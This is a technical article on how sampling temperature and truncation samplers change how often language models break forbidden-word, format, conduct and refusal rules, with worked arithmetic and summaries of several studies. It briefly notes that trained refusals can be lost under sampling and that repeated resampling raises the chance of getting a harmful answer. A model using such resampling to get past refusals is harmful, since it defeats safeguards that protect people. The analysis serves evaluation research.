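# How sampling temperature changes rule-breaking in language models

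## Temperature, decoding and what counts as a failure

Sampling temperature controls how far a large language model's output strays from the text the model scores as most likely. Developers set it low for tasks with one right answer, such as classification, and higher for brainstorming or fiction, where they want variety. Changing the temperature alone can also change how often a model breaks a rule, such as an instruction to avoid a word, answer in a fixed format or refuse a dangerous request. Most experiments used small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) at temperatures between 0 and 2, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to the largest commercial systems.

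### From scores to tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary on the basis of all the text so far. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and this is where temperature comes in. With z_i for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

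p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. According to Mistral AI's *Temperature*, a guide for developers, T = 1 gives the model's original distribution. A lower T stretches the differences between logits and piles probability onto the front-runners, while a higher T shrinks the differences and flattens the distribution. The decoder, the software that picks the tokens, draws one at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

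A toy case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a prompt asks for a description of a beach and forbids the word "sea". The model has written "The waves rolled in from the" and has a vocabulary of only three tokens.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "horizon" | 4 | 88.1% | 72.1% | 57.4% |
| "bay" | 3 | 11.9% | 26.5% | 34.8% |
| "sea" (forbidden) | 0 | 0.03% | 1.3% | 7.8% |

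The odds of one token over another are exp((z_i − z_j) / T) to 1, so they depend only on T and the gap between the two logits. The odds of "horizon" over "sea" are about 2,980 to 1 at T = 0.5, 55 to 1 at T = 1 and 7 to 1 at T = 2. The ranking of the tokens is the same at all three temperatures.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software simply takes the token with the highest logit every time. This is greedy decoding, the limit of the formula as T approaches 0. In the toy case it always yields "horizon". When Mistral AI asked its Mistral 7B model for the best mythical creature in a single word, greedy decoding always produced "Dragon", but at a temperature of only 0.2 the fragment "Un", presumably the start of "Unicorn", became a possible first token.

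### Truncation samplers and the order of operations

Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more. Nearly all of them are poor continuations at any given step, and at high temperature their small probabilities can add up to a large one. Truncation samplers discard unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example from OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a value of 0.1 keeps only the tokens that make up the top 10% of the probability mass. Min-p sets its threshold relative to the most probable token, so a value of 0.05 keeps every token at least one-twentieth as probable as that one.

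Top-k keeps the same tokens whether the decoder truncates before or after applying the temperature, because dividing all logits by the same number doesn't change their order. Top-p and min-p select tokens using their probabilities, which temperature changes, so the order of the two steps can matter. La Rosa (2026) therefore tested both samplers in both orders in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, a comparison of decoding settings on thirteen open-weight models.

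In the beach example at T = 2 with top-p at 0.95, the order of truncation and temperature determines whether the sampler can produce the forbidden word, "sea", at this step. If truncation comes first, it uses the probabilities in the T = 1 column, where "horizon" and "bay" together hold 98.7%. "Sea" is therefore removed, and the draw at T = 2 splits about 62 to 38 between the remaining two. If temperature comes first, "horizon" and "bay" hold only 92.2%, so the sampler has to keep "sea" to reach 95% and draws it 7.8% of the time.

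Min-p at 0.05 gives the same split. "Sea" has 1.8% of the top token's probability at T = 1 and 13.5% at T = 2, so it is removed at T = 1 and kept at T = 2. When temperature is applied first, min-p at 0.05 keeps any token whose logit is within T × ln 20, or about 3T, of the highest, whereas the margin stays at about 3 for every T when truncation is applied first.

Inference engines, the programs that run models, differ in the order in which they apply temperature and filters such as top-p. By default, llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on ordinary hardware, applies top-k, top-p, min-p and then temperature, according to its *README.md*. mistral.rs applies temperature first, according to its page *Sampling parameters*. A paper that reports only "T = 1.5, top-p 0.95" therefore leaves out part of its method.

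Some samplers avoid the difficulty by working on the logits. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest. Temperature scales the standard deviation and the distances between logits by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every T. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li, Garces Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes another sampler with this property. It sorts the logits, divides the gap between each one and the next by the full range from highest to lowest logit and by the token's rank, and cuts where the result is largest. Temperature scales the gap and the range by the same factor, so it cancels out.

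### Default settings

Default temperatures usually lie between 0.6 and 1.0. In July 2026 La Rosa found 0.6 in the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp and 1.0 in the API references of OpenAI and Anthropic. Exceptions include the model cards for Mistral's instruction-tuned models, which recommend 0.15.

Temperature is seldom the only sampling default. Unless the user overrides them, llama.cpp also applies a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05. The configuration file of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct sets temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.9, according to Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025). An older edition of vLLM's *Sampling Parameters*, for a fork of that engine, lists a default temperature of 1.0 and no truncation. Which default applies depends on the order of precedence. Modular's engine uses the user's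 value first, then the model's configuration file, then its own default, so it can run two models at different temperatures when the user specifies nothing. "Default settings" in a methods section may therefore mean a temperature of 0.6 with unlikely tokens excluded, or 1.0 with the whole vocabulary available.

The permitted temperature ranges also differ. OpenAI accepts values from 0 to 2, while an older Anthropic reference page gives a maximum of 1.0. Setting the temperature can return an error on some newer models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026).

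### Kinds of rule

In a constraint-following task, the output must satisfy a checkable rule, either stated in the prompt or learned in training. Four kinds of rule recur in the experiments.

The simplest rules forbid certain content. For example, a model may be asked to describe a beach without using the word "sea", which a program can check with a string search. One use of the forbidden content anywhere in the answer breaks the rule, so every token the model samples is another chance to break it.

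A required format, by contrast, means that something must be present and correctly formed. A prompt may require a JSON object (a standard data format) with certain fields, or a closing sentence of the form "The final answer is 26", which La Rosa's prompts required. A single missing bracket can make an otherwise good answer fail.

Other rules in a prompt govern conduct, and searching for a fixed string can't reliably detect violations. For example, a company might instruct its customer-service assistant never to promise a refund. The sentence "we will make sure you get your money back" breaks that rule without containing the word "refund". Checking for such violations takes a human reader or a judge model, which is a language model that labels outputs as violations, refusals or neither. These rules overlap with the first two kinds, since prompts usually state forbidden words and formats too,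 and the practical difference is how one checks for violations.

For trained refusals, the developer has trained the model to decline certain requests, such as one for working malware, without needing a rule in the prompt. A lost refusal is a case where the model declines a request under greedy decoding but the same model answers it when the decoder samples.

Decoding software can enforce some rules itself. OpenAI lets developers add a bias to the logit of any token before sampling, and a value of −100 effectively bans the token. Another option forces the output to match a JSON schema. When such controls are on, a test of the rules they enforce measures the decoder rather than the model's own rule-following, and temperature has little effect on the result.

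### Three outcomes

Mistral AI warns that when the temperature is too high, a model will struggle to follow instructions and will produce nonsense. These are different failures, but a single failure rate often combines them. An output can obey the rule, break it in coherent text (a violation), or be a broken output, which is incoherent, runs to the token limit or contains nothing a grader can grade.

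La Rosa's study measures accuracy rather than obedience, but it shows how easily a grader can confuse different kinds of failure or miss them. It used two tasks: GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numeric answers, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. When a response lacked the requested closing sentence, the grading program took the last number or the last letter in parentheses as the answer. Incoherent text usually contains a number, so the program graded gibberish as a wrong answer on GSM8K but as unparseable on MMLU-Pro. Mistral-7B left out the closing sentence in 26 to 32% of its GSM8K answers at every temperature tested, but the text was readable and the fallback still found the answers, so the accuracy score did not register these format violations.

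Even hitting the token limit is an imperfect sign of breakdown. OLMo-3 and Qwen3.5 hit a limit of 1,024 tokens on 47% and 29% of MMLU-Pro questions at T = 0.7, which La Rosa attributes to their long answers. In a sample of Llama-3.1-8B outputs that hit the limit, a judge model labelled all those from T = 0.7 as coherent text cut short and all those from T = 1.3 as degenerate.

The score for broken output depends on the rule. A page of gibberish without the word "sea" passes a string search for that word but fails any JSON check. As a reply to a request for malware, it neither refuses nor helps, so the verdict depends on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions. The choice of denominator also matters. Suppose that at a low temperature 10 of 100 answers break the rule and all 100 are readable, while at a high temperature 10 break the rule and another 40 are unreadable. The combined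 failure rate, which counts both, rises from 10% to 50%. The violation rate, the share of all outputs that break the rule at a stated temperature and truncation setting, stays at 10%. Among readable answers, the share that break the rule rises from 10% to 17%. All three descriptions are correct, but a reader who saw only one could draw quite different conclusions about temperature depending on which it was.

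Compliance rates are easy to misread because "comply" has two meanings. In papers on refusals, it usually means that the model answered the harmful request, so a high rate is bad, while in papers on instruction-following it means that the model obeyed. Under the definitions above, complying with a harmful request is a violation.

### Three ways to count violations

The average violation rate is the share of all outputs, across all prompts, that break a rule. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose outcome differs between repeated runs or between settings. The any-of-k rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of k samples breaks a rule.

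The average violation rate, the flip rate between two runs, and the rate of failing at least once in k samples can differ widely on the same model. Let v be the chance that a given prompt produces a violation in one sample, and assume samples are independent. The prompt contributes v to the average. Its result flips between two runs with probability 2v(1 − v), and it fails at least once in k samples with probability 1 − (1 − v)^k. Suppose one model has v = 0.1 on each of 100 prompts, while another always fails on 10 of them and never on the other 90. Both have an average violation rate of 10%, but the expected flip rate is 18% for the first model and zero for the second. With ten samples per prompt, the expected share of prompts that fail at least once is 65% for the first model and still 10% for the second.

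A flip rate doesn't show whether failures became more or less common. If a temperature change causes five of every hundred prompts to switch from pass to fail and another five to switch from fail to pass, the flip rate is 10% but the average failure rate doesn't change. The flip rate also grows with the number of runs. Over ten runs, the first model above would show mixed outcomes on about 65% of prompts, not 18%. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee a flip rate of zero either. Anthropic cautions that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0, so an experiment that attributes flips to temperature needs repeated runs at T = 0 as a baseline.

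The relevant measure depends on who is using the model. A company that sends each customer one automated reply cares about the average. The any-of-10 rate matters for someone who wants a harmful answer and can resend the request ten times, because they need only one success.

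## What the arithmetic of sampling predicts

For an idealised model, the softmax formula is enough to work out how the violation rate changes with temperature. The simplest case, a single token with two options, shows why the same temperature increase can make a model break a rule more often on one prompt and less often on another.

### One token, two options

Suppose the model must choose between one forbidden token and one allowed token, and gives the forbidden one a probability of p at T = 1. The odds between two tokens, exp((z_i − z_j) / T), equal exp(z_i − z_j) raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1 the odds of the forbidden token are p / (1 − p), so at any other temperature

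odds at T = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 moves the odds closer to even, because the exponent 1/T is then below 1, and a temperature below 1 moves them further from even. Raising T therefore lowers the violation rate when the forbidden token is more likely than the allowed one and raises it when the forbidden token is less likely. For example, a forbidden token with p = 0.9 at T = 1 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 81 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 3 to 1 at T = 2.

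| Test set | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with p = 0.9 | 100% | 99% | 90% | 75% |
| All prompts with p = 0.1 | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| Half of each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One-fifth with p = 0.9, the rest with p = 0.1 | 20% | 21% | 26% | 35% |

On the half-and-half test set, the average violation rate is 50% at every temperature, even though the rate on each prompt changes. Looking only at the average would suggest that temperature has no effect. The average would rise with temperature if fewer prompts favoured the forbidden token and fall if more did. The slope therefore depends on the choice of prompts, which is one reason to measure semantic pressure, the probability that the model gives the forbidden word when no rule forbids it.

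The same thing happens when p varies smoothly from prompt to prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test on which the chance of a correct answer at T = 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The average score is 50% both at T = 1 and under greedy decoding, but greedy decoding rounds each question's chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. If the chances are instead spread evenly between one-third and 1, greedy decoding raises the average from 67% to 75%. The same arithmetic applies to violation rates.

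### Many alternatives

With more than two options, each token's probability at temperature T is its probability at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T, divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. The number of allowed tokens can therefore make a large difference. Suppose a forbidden token has a probability of 0.9 and 100 allowed tokens have 0.001 each. At T = 2, the forbidden token's probability falls to √0.9 / (√0.9 + 100 × √0.001), or about 0.23. If a single allowed token had the whole remaining 0.1, the forbidden token's probability would fall only to 0.75.

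A lemma proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) implies that ln p_i changes with temperature T at the rate (m − z_i) / T², where p_i and z_i are token i's probability and logit, and m is the average logit weighted by the probabilities at T. A small rise in temperature therefore makes tokens with logits below m more likely and tokens with logits above m less likely. The most likely token's logit is never below m, so its probability never rises with temperature. Other tokens may become more likely at first and less likely later, because m falls as probability shifts to tokens with lower logits.

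As temperature rises, a forbidden token that is a strong second choice can become more likely and then less likely. Suppose that at T = 1 the allowed favourite has a probability of 0.8, the forbidden token 0.1 and 100 other tokens 0.001 each. The forbidden token's probability is 1.5% at T = 0.5 and 10% at T = 1. It peaks at about 11.4% near T = 1.25 and falls to 7.2% at T = 2. By then the 100 other tokens together have 72% of the probability, and in real text most such tokens would be poor continuations. A falling violation rate at high temperature may therefore reflect more broken output rather than better rule-following.

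Real tails are much longer than 100 tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tokens it took to reach 90% of the probability at one step of a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It took 4 tokens at T = 1 and 51,845 at T = 2, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000. The two-option formula is therefore a reasonable approximation at low temperatures, where the tail has almost no probability, but a poor one well above T = 1.

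### From one token to a whole answer

A ban on a word applies to the whole answer, so small risks add up. Let e be the probability that the model slips at any one token, and n the number of tokens. If every step carries the same risk and one slip breaks the rule, then

violation rate = 1 − (1 − e)^n

Suppose the per-token slip probability e is 0.001 at T = 1. The odds formula then gives about 0.00005 at T = 0.7 and 0.005 at T = 1.3. Over 500 tokens, the violation rate is 3% at T = 0.7, 39% at T = 1 and 91% at T = 1.3.

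| Length of answer | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 50 tokens | 0.3% | 5% | 22% |
| 500 tokens | 3% | 39% | 91% |
| 5,000 tokens | 23% | 99% | 100% |

Multiplying n by e gives a quick approximation. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses this product as an upper limit on the chance that a model makes any error when copying a string of bits. The product is close to the exact answer when it is far below 1, but for 500 tokens at T = 1 it gives 50% instead of 39%.

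The formula is much older than its application to rule-breaking. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace its use as an argument against language models to Yann LeCun, who argued in 2023 that models that write one token at a time must drift into error on long outputs. At an error rate of 1% per token, 37% of 100-token outputs would be free of errors. LeCun's argument and the calculation for rule-breaking rest on the same strong assumptions.

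The risk of a slip varies from token to token, though the calculation treats every step as independent and equally risky. In a description of a beach, the word "sea" doesn't fit at most tokens but fits easily at a few. Arbuzov and colleagues make a similar objection to LeCun's version. In the studies they draw on, only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context, and they propose a high error rate for those and a very low one for the rest. They present this as a synthesis of other people's results and haven't fitted it to data. If the whole risk of the 500-token answer falls on ten tokens with a slip probability of 0.05 each at T = 1, the violation rate at that temperature is about 40%, almost the same as before. The rate is 14% at T = 0.7 and 63% at T = 1.3, compared with 3% and 91% when the risk is spread evenly. Two prompts with equal violation rates at T = 1 can therefore have very different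 rates after the same change in temperature.

The risk can also change as the text grows. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) first assume constant accuracy, which gives a success rate of p^t over t steps, where p is now the accuracy of one step. They then test that assumption. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, one word per turn. Accuracy per turn fell during the task. When they planted wrong sums in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, so errors made new errors more likely, although models that reason before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. The kind of step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models made more errors in recognising duplicates as a task went on, but none in keeping count of the records.

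For a forbidden word, these findings undermine the formula less than they first appear to, because it needs only the chance of a slip at each step *given that none has happened yet*. One use of "sea" may make a second more likely, but the answer has already failed by then. Harmless slips could still matter, for instance if an odd phrase leads the text towards the forbidden word. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) gives a rough idea of the error from assuming independence. In a comparison of token choices by pairs of models, a calculation that assumed independent rounds overestimated agreement for all 43 pairs, because disagreements cluster, but only by a little over two percentage points. On mathematics problems, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) treats a constant error rate as a null model and remarks on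 how close real systems come to it. The formula here also seems best treated as a baseline from which to measure departures.

The slip probabilities at T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 come from a formula that assumes only two options per step. If there is also a long tail of other options, they absorb part of the probability that moves away from the favourite token as temperature rises. The forbidden token's probability then grows more slowly than the table implies and may eventually shrink, so the 91% at T = 1.3 is more doubtful than the 3% at T = 0.7.

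*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes in its mathematics that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This holds exactly when the grader searches the output for a forbidden word, because the decoder can't take a token back. It may not hold for a rule about conduct, since an assistant that starts to promise a refund can correct itself in the next sentence, and a judge model might then pass the answer. If a model reasons before it answers and the grader reads only the answer, an error in the reasoning may also not show up in the answer.

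Prediction is also harder because the decoder applies temperature to each token, not to the answer as a whole. Mattei and Loureiro show with a two-token model that the variety of complete outputs can even fall as the temperature rises. Applying temperature token by token can also reverse a prediction about violations. Suppose an answer opens with "The waves" 60% of the time and "The sand" 40% of the time. After "The waves" the model uses the forbidden word with probability 0.55, and after "The sand" it never does. At T = 1 the violation rate is 0.6 × 0.55, or 33%. Applying the odds formula to whole answers would give 20% at T = 0.5 and zero under greedy decoding. The actual rate is 41% at T = 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding, which takes the likelier opening and then the likelier continuation. The violation rate at low temperature depends on whether the greedy answer breaks the rule, even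 if most answers sampled at T = 1 obey it.

### Truncation and repeated draws

Top-p can turn a small violation probability into zero and a large one into certainty. In the two-option prompts at T = 0.7, without truncation, the forbidden token has about a 96% chance of being sampled where it is the more likely token and 4% where it is the less likely one. If the decoder applies top-p of 0.95 after temperature, the more likely token reaches the threshold alone and the other is removed, so these rates become 100% and 0%. When the temperature rises to about 0.75, the more likely token's share drops below 95%, and the other token's probability jumps from zero to about 5%.

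With top-p sampling, the violation rate in a long answer jumps abruptly as temperature rises. If an answer has 500 tokens, each with only two options and a slip probability of 0.001 at T = 1, top-p at 0.95 removes the forbidden token at every step until T reaches about 2.35. Below that temperature, the violation rate is zero. Just above it, the slip probability is 5% per token, and at least one violation in the answer is almost certain.

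The long tail of a real vocabulary brings the cliff to a lower temperature, because top-p must admit more tokens to reach its probability threshold as temperature rises. Roush and colleagues found that, in generations by ten models, top-p at 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens per step at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2. They applied temperature before top-p, which is the default in HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang.

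Repeated draws can turn a modest probability of rule-breaking into a large one. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing a violation on each draw at T = 1, the chance of at least one violation in 10 draws is 65%. Temperature changes this figure sharply, to about 12% at T = 0.5 and 94% at T = 2. With greedy decoding, the figure is 0% however many times the prompt is run.

In the half-and-half test set, the average violation rate stays at 50% at every temperature, but the any-of-10 rate rises from 50% under greedy decoding to 56% at T = 0.5, 83% at T = 1 and 97% at T = 2. The prompts that favour the forbidden token almost always fail at least once in ten draws at any of these temperatures, so the increase comes from the other half.

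The 65% figure applies to a single prompt, or to a set in which every prompt has the same 10% risk. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses what happens when success rates differ between problems. The chance of failing all k attempts falls exponentially with k on each problem, but the average over a benchmark can improve much more slowly if enough problems have success rates close to zero. Similarly, if many prompts in a test set have a very low risk of violation, the any-of-k rate keeps rising slowly long after the riskier prompts have all produced violations, so one can't reliably extrapolate from ten draws to a thousand using the average rate alone.

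### Predictions that experiments can test

**The direction of the effect depends on the prompt.** As T rises from 0, the violation rate should fall on prompts where the greedy answer breaks the rule and rise on prompts where it obeys. Testing this requires sorting the prompts by their greedy result before averaging. The closest existing test concerns correct answers rather than obedience. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four open-weight models and questions on code, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Nearly all the success curves either started at 1 and declined, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then declined. On some easy questions, the greedy answer was wrong, but a very small amount of randomness was enough to change it.

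This fits the prediction well at low temperatures. The eventual decline in both groups doesn't apply directly to rule-breaking, because gibberish is always a wrong answer to a mathematics question but may pass a check for a forbidden word.

Benchmark averages are also consistent with a mix of both kinds of prompts. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of its tasks at T = 1 and 20.4% at T = 0, while Devstral-2 did equally well at T = 0.2 and T = 0. The Devstral-2 result is only weak evidence that temperature doesn't affect that model's performance, because the two temperatures are so close.

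**Longer answers make the temperature curve steeper, until the violation rate nears 100%.** An experimenter could test this by asking for descriptions of 50 and 500 tokens, with the same forbidden word, at several temperatures. If every token carries the same risk, raising T from 0.7 to 1.3 should increase the violation rate by about 22 percentage points for the short answers and 89 for the long ones. A much smaller gap between the two increases would suggest that the risk is concentrated in a few places that the short answers already contain. Very long answers would not suit this test because nearly all of them already break the rule at T = 1, which leaves little room for an increase.

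**Repeated greedy runs should give each prompt a violation rate of either 0% or 100%.** In practice, small numerical differences between runs can change which token is chosen when the top two are almost equally likely. Felicio found exact ties for the most likely token at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps when models ran in a common 16-bit number format, which would mean about six ties in a 500-token answer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also found that scores varied across ten repeated runs at T = 0. Intermediate rates under greedy decoding therefore don't refute the arithmetic, but they should be rare and should involve near-ties between tokens. Apart from such cases, a greedy violation rate of 10% on 100 prompts means that ten prompts always fail. The greedy result would be the same whether the other 90 each had a 1% or a 45% risk of violation at T = 1.

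## Experiments on forbidden words

A prompt that asks for a one-word answer and forbids the obvious word is close to the single draw that the odds formula describes. One large experiment with such prompts collected both greedy (T = 0) and sampled (T = 1) answers to the same prompts, which allows a limited comparison. Other forbidden-word studies used longer answers or examined the model's internal workings, mostly at a single decoding setting.

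### Semantic pressure

Describing a beach without the word "sea" is easier than naming the capital of France without the word "Paris". Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how the difficulty of avoiding a word varies in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The test set had 2,500 prompts, each with one natural single-word answer, such as "Spill the ___" (beans) or "The capital of France is ___". A judge model answered every candidate prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched.

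Each prompt asked for exactly one English word. Half the runs added an instruction not to use the natural answer, X. In those runs, Rana drew 16 samples at T = 1.0 and top-p 0.9 (40,000 in total) and one greedy answer for each prompt. An answer broke the rule if it contained X as a whole word, in any capitalisation.

Rana calculated semantic pressure, written P₀, from the prompts without the rule, as the probability that the answer's first word is X:

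P₀ = Σ_v P(v | prompt) × P(word ends | prompt, v)

The sum runs over the spellings v of X, which differ in capitalisation and in whether they start with a space. P(v | prompt) is the product of the probabilities of v's tokens, multiplied by the probability that the next token doesn't continue the word, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris".

Violations rose with pressure. They made up 5% of samples where P₀ was below 0.2, 14% between 0.2 and 0.4, about 22% between 0.4 and 0.8, and 44% at 0.8 or above. Rana fitted a logistic curve to the samples:

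violation rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The curve puts the violation rate at 5% when P₀ = 0, 17% when P₀ = 0.5 and 45% when P₀ = 1. The model therefore follows the rule more often than not, even when it would otherwise be certain to give the forbidden word. The curve fits the five group averages closely (R² = 0.93) but describes individual prompts much less well. Many prompts with high P₀ never produced a violation, and some with low P₀ often did.

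These figures come from the latest version of the paper. Rana found errors in the first version (January 2026), including one in the pressure measure, and reran every experiment, so figures quoted from the first version differ.

### Greedy and sampled answers

Rana used the greedy answers only to sort prompts into failures and successes before studying the model's internals. The counts also give a violation rate under greedy decoding, which Rana didn't compare with the sampled rate.

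| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Greedy violations | Greedy rate | Sampled rate (T = 1, top-p 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 62 | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 593 | 124 | 20.9% | 19.6% |
| 0.8 or above | 903 | 438 | 48.5% | 43.9% |
| All prompts | 2,500 | 624 | 25.0% | 22.7% |

Greedy decoding broke the rule slightly more often than sampling in every group, so on these prompts the most likely answer was no safer than a random draw. At high pressure, the greedy rate is just above the 95% confidence interval for the sampled rate (41% to 47%), while at low pressure it is inside the interval. A proper test would compare the two results prompt by prompt, which should be possible with the outputs Rana published.

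The averages also combine opposite changes on individual prompts, because sampling can only lower the violation rate where the greedy answer breaks the rule and only raise it where the greedy answer obeys. Even if every sampled violation at low pressure came from the 62 prompts with a greedy violation, those prompts would average a violation rate of only about 87%, so at least 13% of their samples avoided the word. The published totals are not enough to determine how much the rate rose on the other 942 prompts.

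The comparison doesn't isolate temperature, because the sampled runs also used top-p, which makes sampling identical to greedy decoding wherever one token has at least 90% of the probability. Sampling from the full vocabulary at T = 1 might therefore have differed more from greedy decoding. The comparison also covers only two settings, so it doesn't show how rule-breaking changes between them or at temperatures above 1.

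### Why the instruction fails

Qwen2.5-7B processes text through 28 layers in sequence, numbered 0 to 27. To find where obedient and disobedient answers diverge, Rana used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into token probabilities. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word has almost no probability in either group. The difference appears in layers 22 to 27.

Without the rule, the first token of the forbidden word had an average probability of about 0.94 on high-pressure prompts, both where the model obeyed the rule once it was added and where it didn't. Adding the rule lowered the average to 0.22 on prompts where the greedy answer succeeded, but only to 0.86 where it failed. In most failures, then, the last layers suppress the word weakly or not at all. Part of the gap between 0.22 and 0.86 follows from the definition of failure, since a greedy answer can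 contain the word only if the word is probable under the rule.

Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. In the last layer, the feed-forward network added 12.4 logits to the forbidden word in high-pressure failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Rana then copied the late-layer state from a run without the rule into a run with it. This raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed the rule, which is good evidence that the late-layer state causes the suppression and doesn't merely reflect it. Copying the state in layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect.

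The instruction made the forbidden word *more* likely in about 16% of all prompts (27% of failures and 13% of successes). This was typical of the rare failures at low pressure, where the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Naming a word the model was unlikely to use can evidently lead the model to use it. Rana suggests describing a category instead, for example "Do not mention any cities", but hasn't tested whether this works.

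### Predictions for other temperatures

The forbidden word's probability with the rule in place, not semantic pressure, is what predicts the effect of temperature. For two illustrative prompts where this probability is 0.86 and 0.22, the odds formula gives the following violation rates.

| Probability under the rule at T = 1 | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 100% | 97% | 86% | 71% |
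| 0.22 | 0% | 7% | 22% | 35% |
| Average of 438 prompts at 0.86 and 465 at 0.22 | 49% | 51% | 53% | 52% |

This prediction still needs testing. The two values are Rana's average probabilities for the first token of the forbidden word. That token can also begin other words, so the probabilities of the complete words are lower. The formula also ignores the many other tokens with low probabilities, and this omission matters most at T = 2.

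If the prediction is roughly right, Rana's high-pressure prompts resemble the half-and-half test set: between greedy decoding and T = 2, the average barely changes, while the rate falls by 29 percentage points on one kind of prompt and rises by 35 on the other. Testing this would take little compute. On 1,071 of Rana's prompts, the forbidden word in its usual spelling is a single token. One pass through the model gives the logits for that token and the alternatives, and a researcher could use them to calculate the chance of drawing it first at any temperature, without sampling any answers.

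The table also shows that lowering the temperature can make the forbidden word certain. At T = 1, resending the 0.86 prompt produces an obedient answer about one time in seven. At T = 0.5 the chance falls to about one in forty, and with greedy decoding it is zero. If top-p sampling at 0.9 is applied after temperature, the forbidden word is already certain at T = 0.5.

Truncation can cause a similar collapse even when software is designed to suppress the word. *Antislop* (2025) describes a decoder that backtracks when a banned phrase appears, lowers its probability and samples again. In one example, the model began "The art of Tapestry" with "Tapestry" banned. After the reduction, "Mural" still had only one-twentieth of the probability of "Tapestry". Min-p at 0.1 therefore discarded "Mural", and the decoder had to choose "Tapestry" again. Applying T = 2 before min-p would have raised the ratio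 to about 0.22 and kept "Mural" available. The system can also enforce a hard ban, which avoids the problem.

### Taboo, with and without enforcement

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word for someone else to guess without using certain related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open-weight models, Gemma-3-4B and gpt-oss-20b. They asked for descriptions of at most 30 words that avoided the forbidden words and any words with the same root. They ran gpt-oss-20b with and without a written reasoning stage before the answer.

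The experiments compared an instruction in the prompt with two forms of constrained decoding, in which software blocks forbidden output. One version banned matching tokens before generation began. The other let the model complete a word, checked it and backtracked if it was forbidden. The table shows the share of valid descriptions.

| Model | No rule | Rule in prompt | Tokens banned in advance | Check and backtrack |
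|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

Stating the rule reduced the share of Gemma's descriptions containing an exact forbidden word from 52% to 2.6%, a far larger drop than Qwen's on high-pressure prompts. The models and languages differ, but the task probably explains much of the difference. A 30-word description can avoid a forbidden word in many ways, whereas in Rana's prompts the forbidden word is the only natural answer.

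Constrained decoding almost eliminated forbidden words, and most of the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the word to be guessed. In gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, 17.5% of descriptions gave it away under constrained decoding, compared with 3% with the prompt alone. Blocking some tokens raises the probability of the others, including those that spell the word to be guessed, which the prompt didn't explicitly forbid.

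Banning tokens in advance was also imprecise. It removed an average of 469 tokens per card, and 2,171 on one card whose forbidden Italian phrase contained the common words "per" and "la". Even so, people guessed the word from 38% of descriptions written under constrained decoding, compared with 23% of those written with the rule in the prompt.

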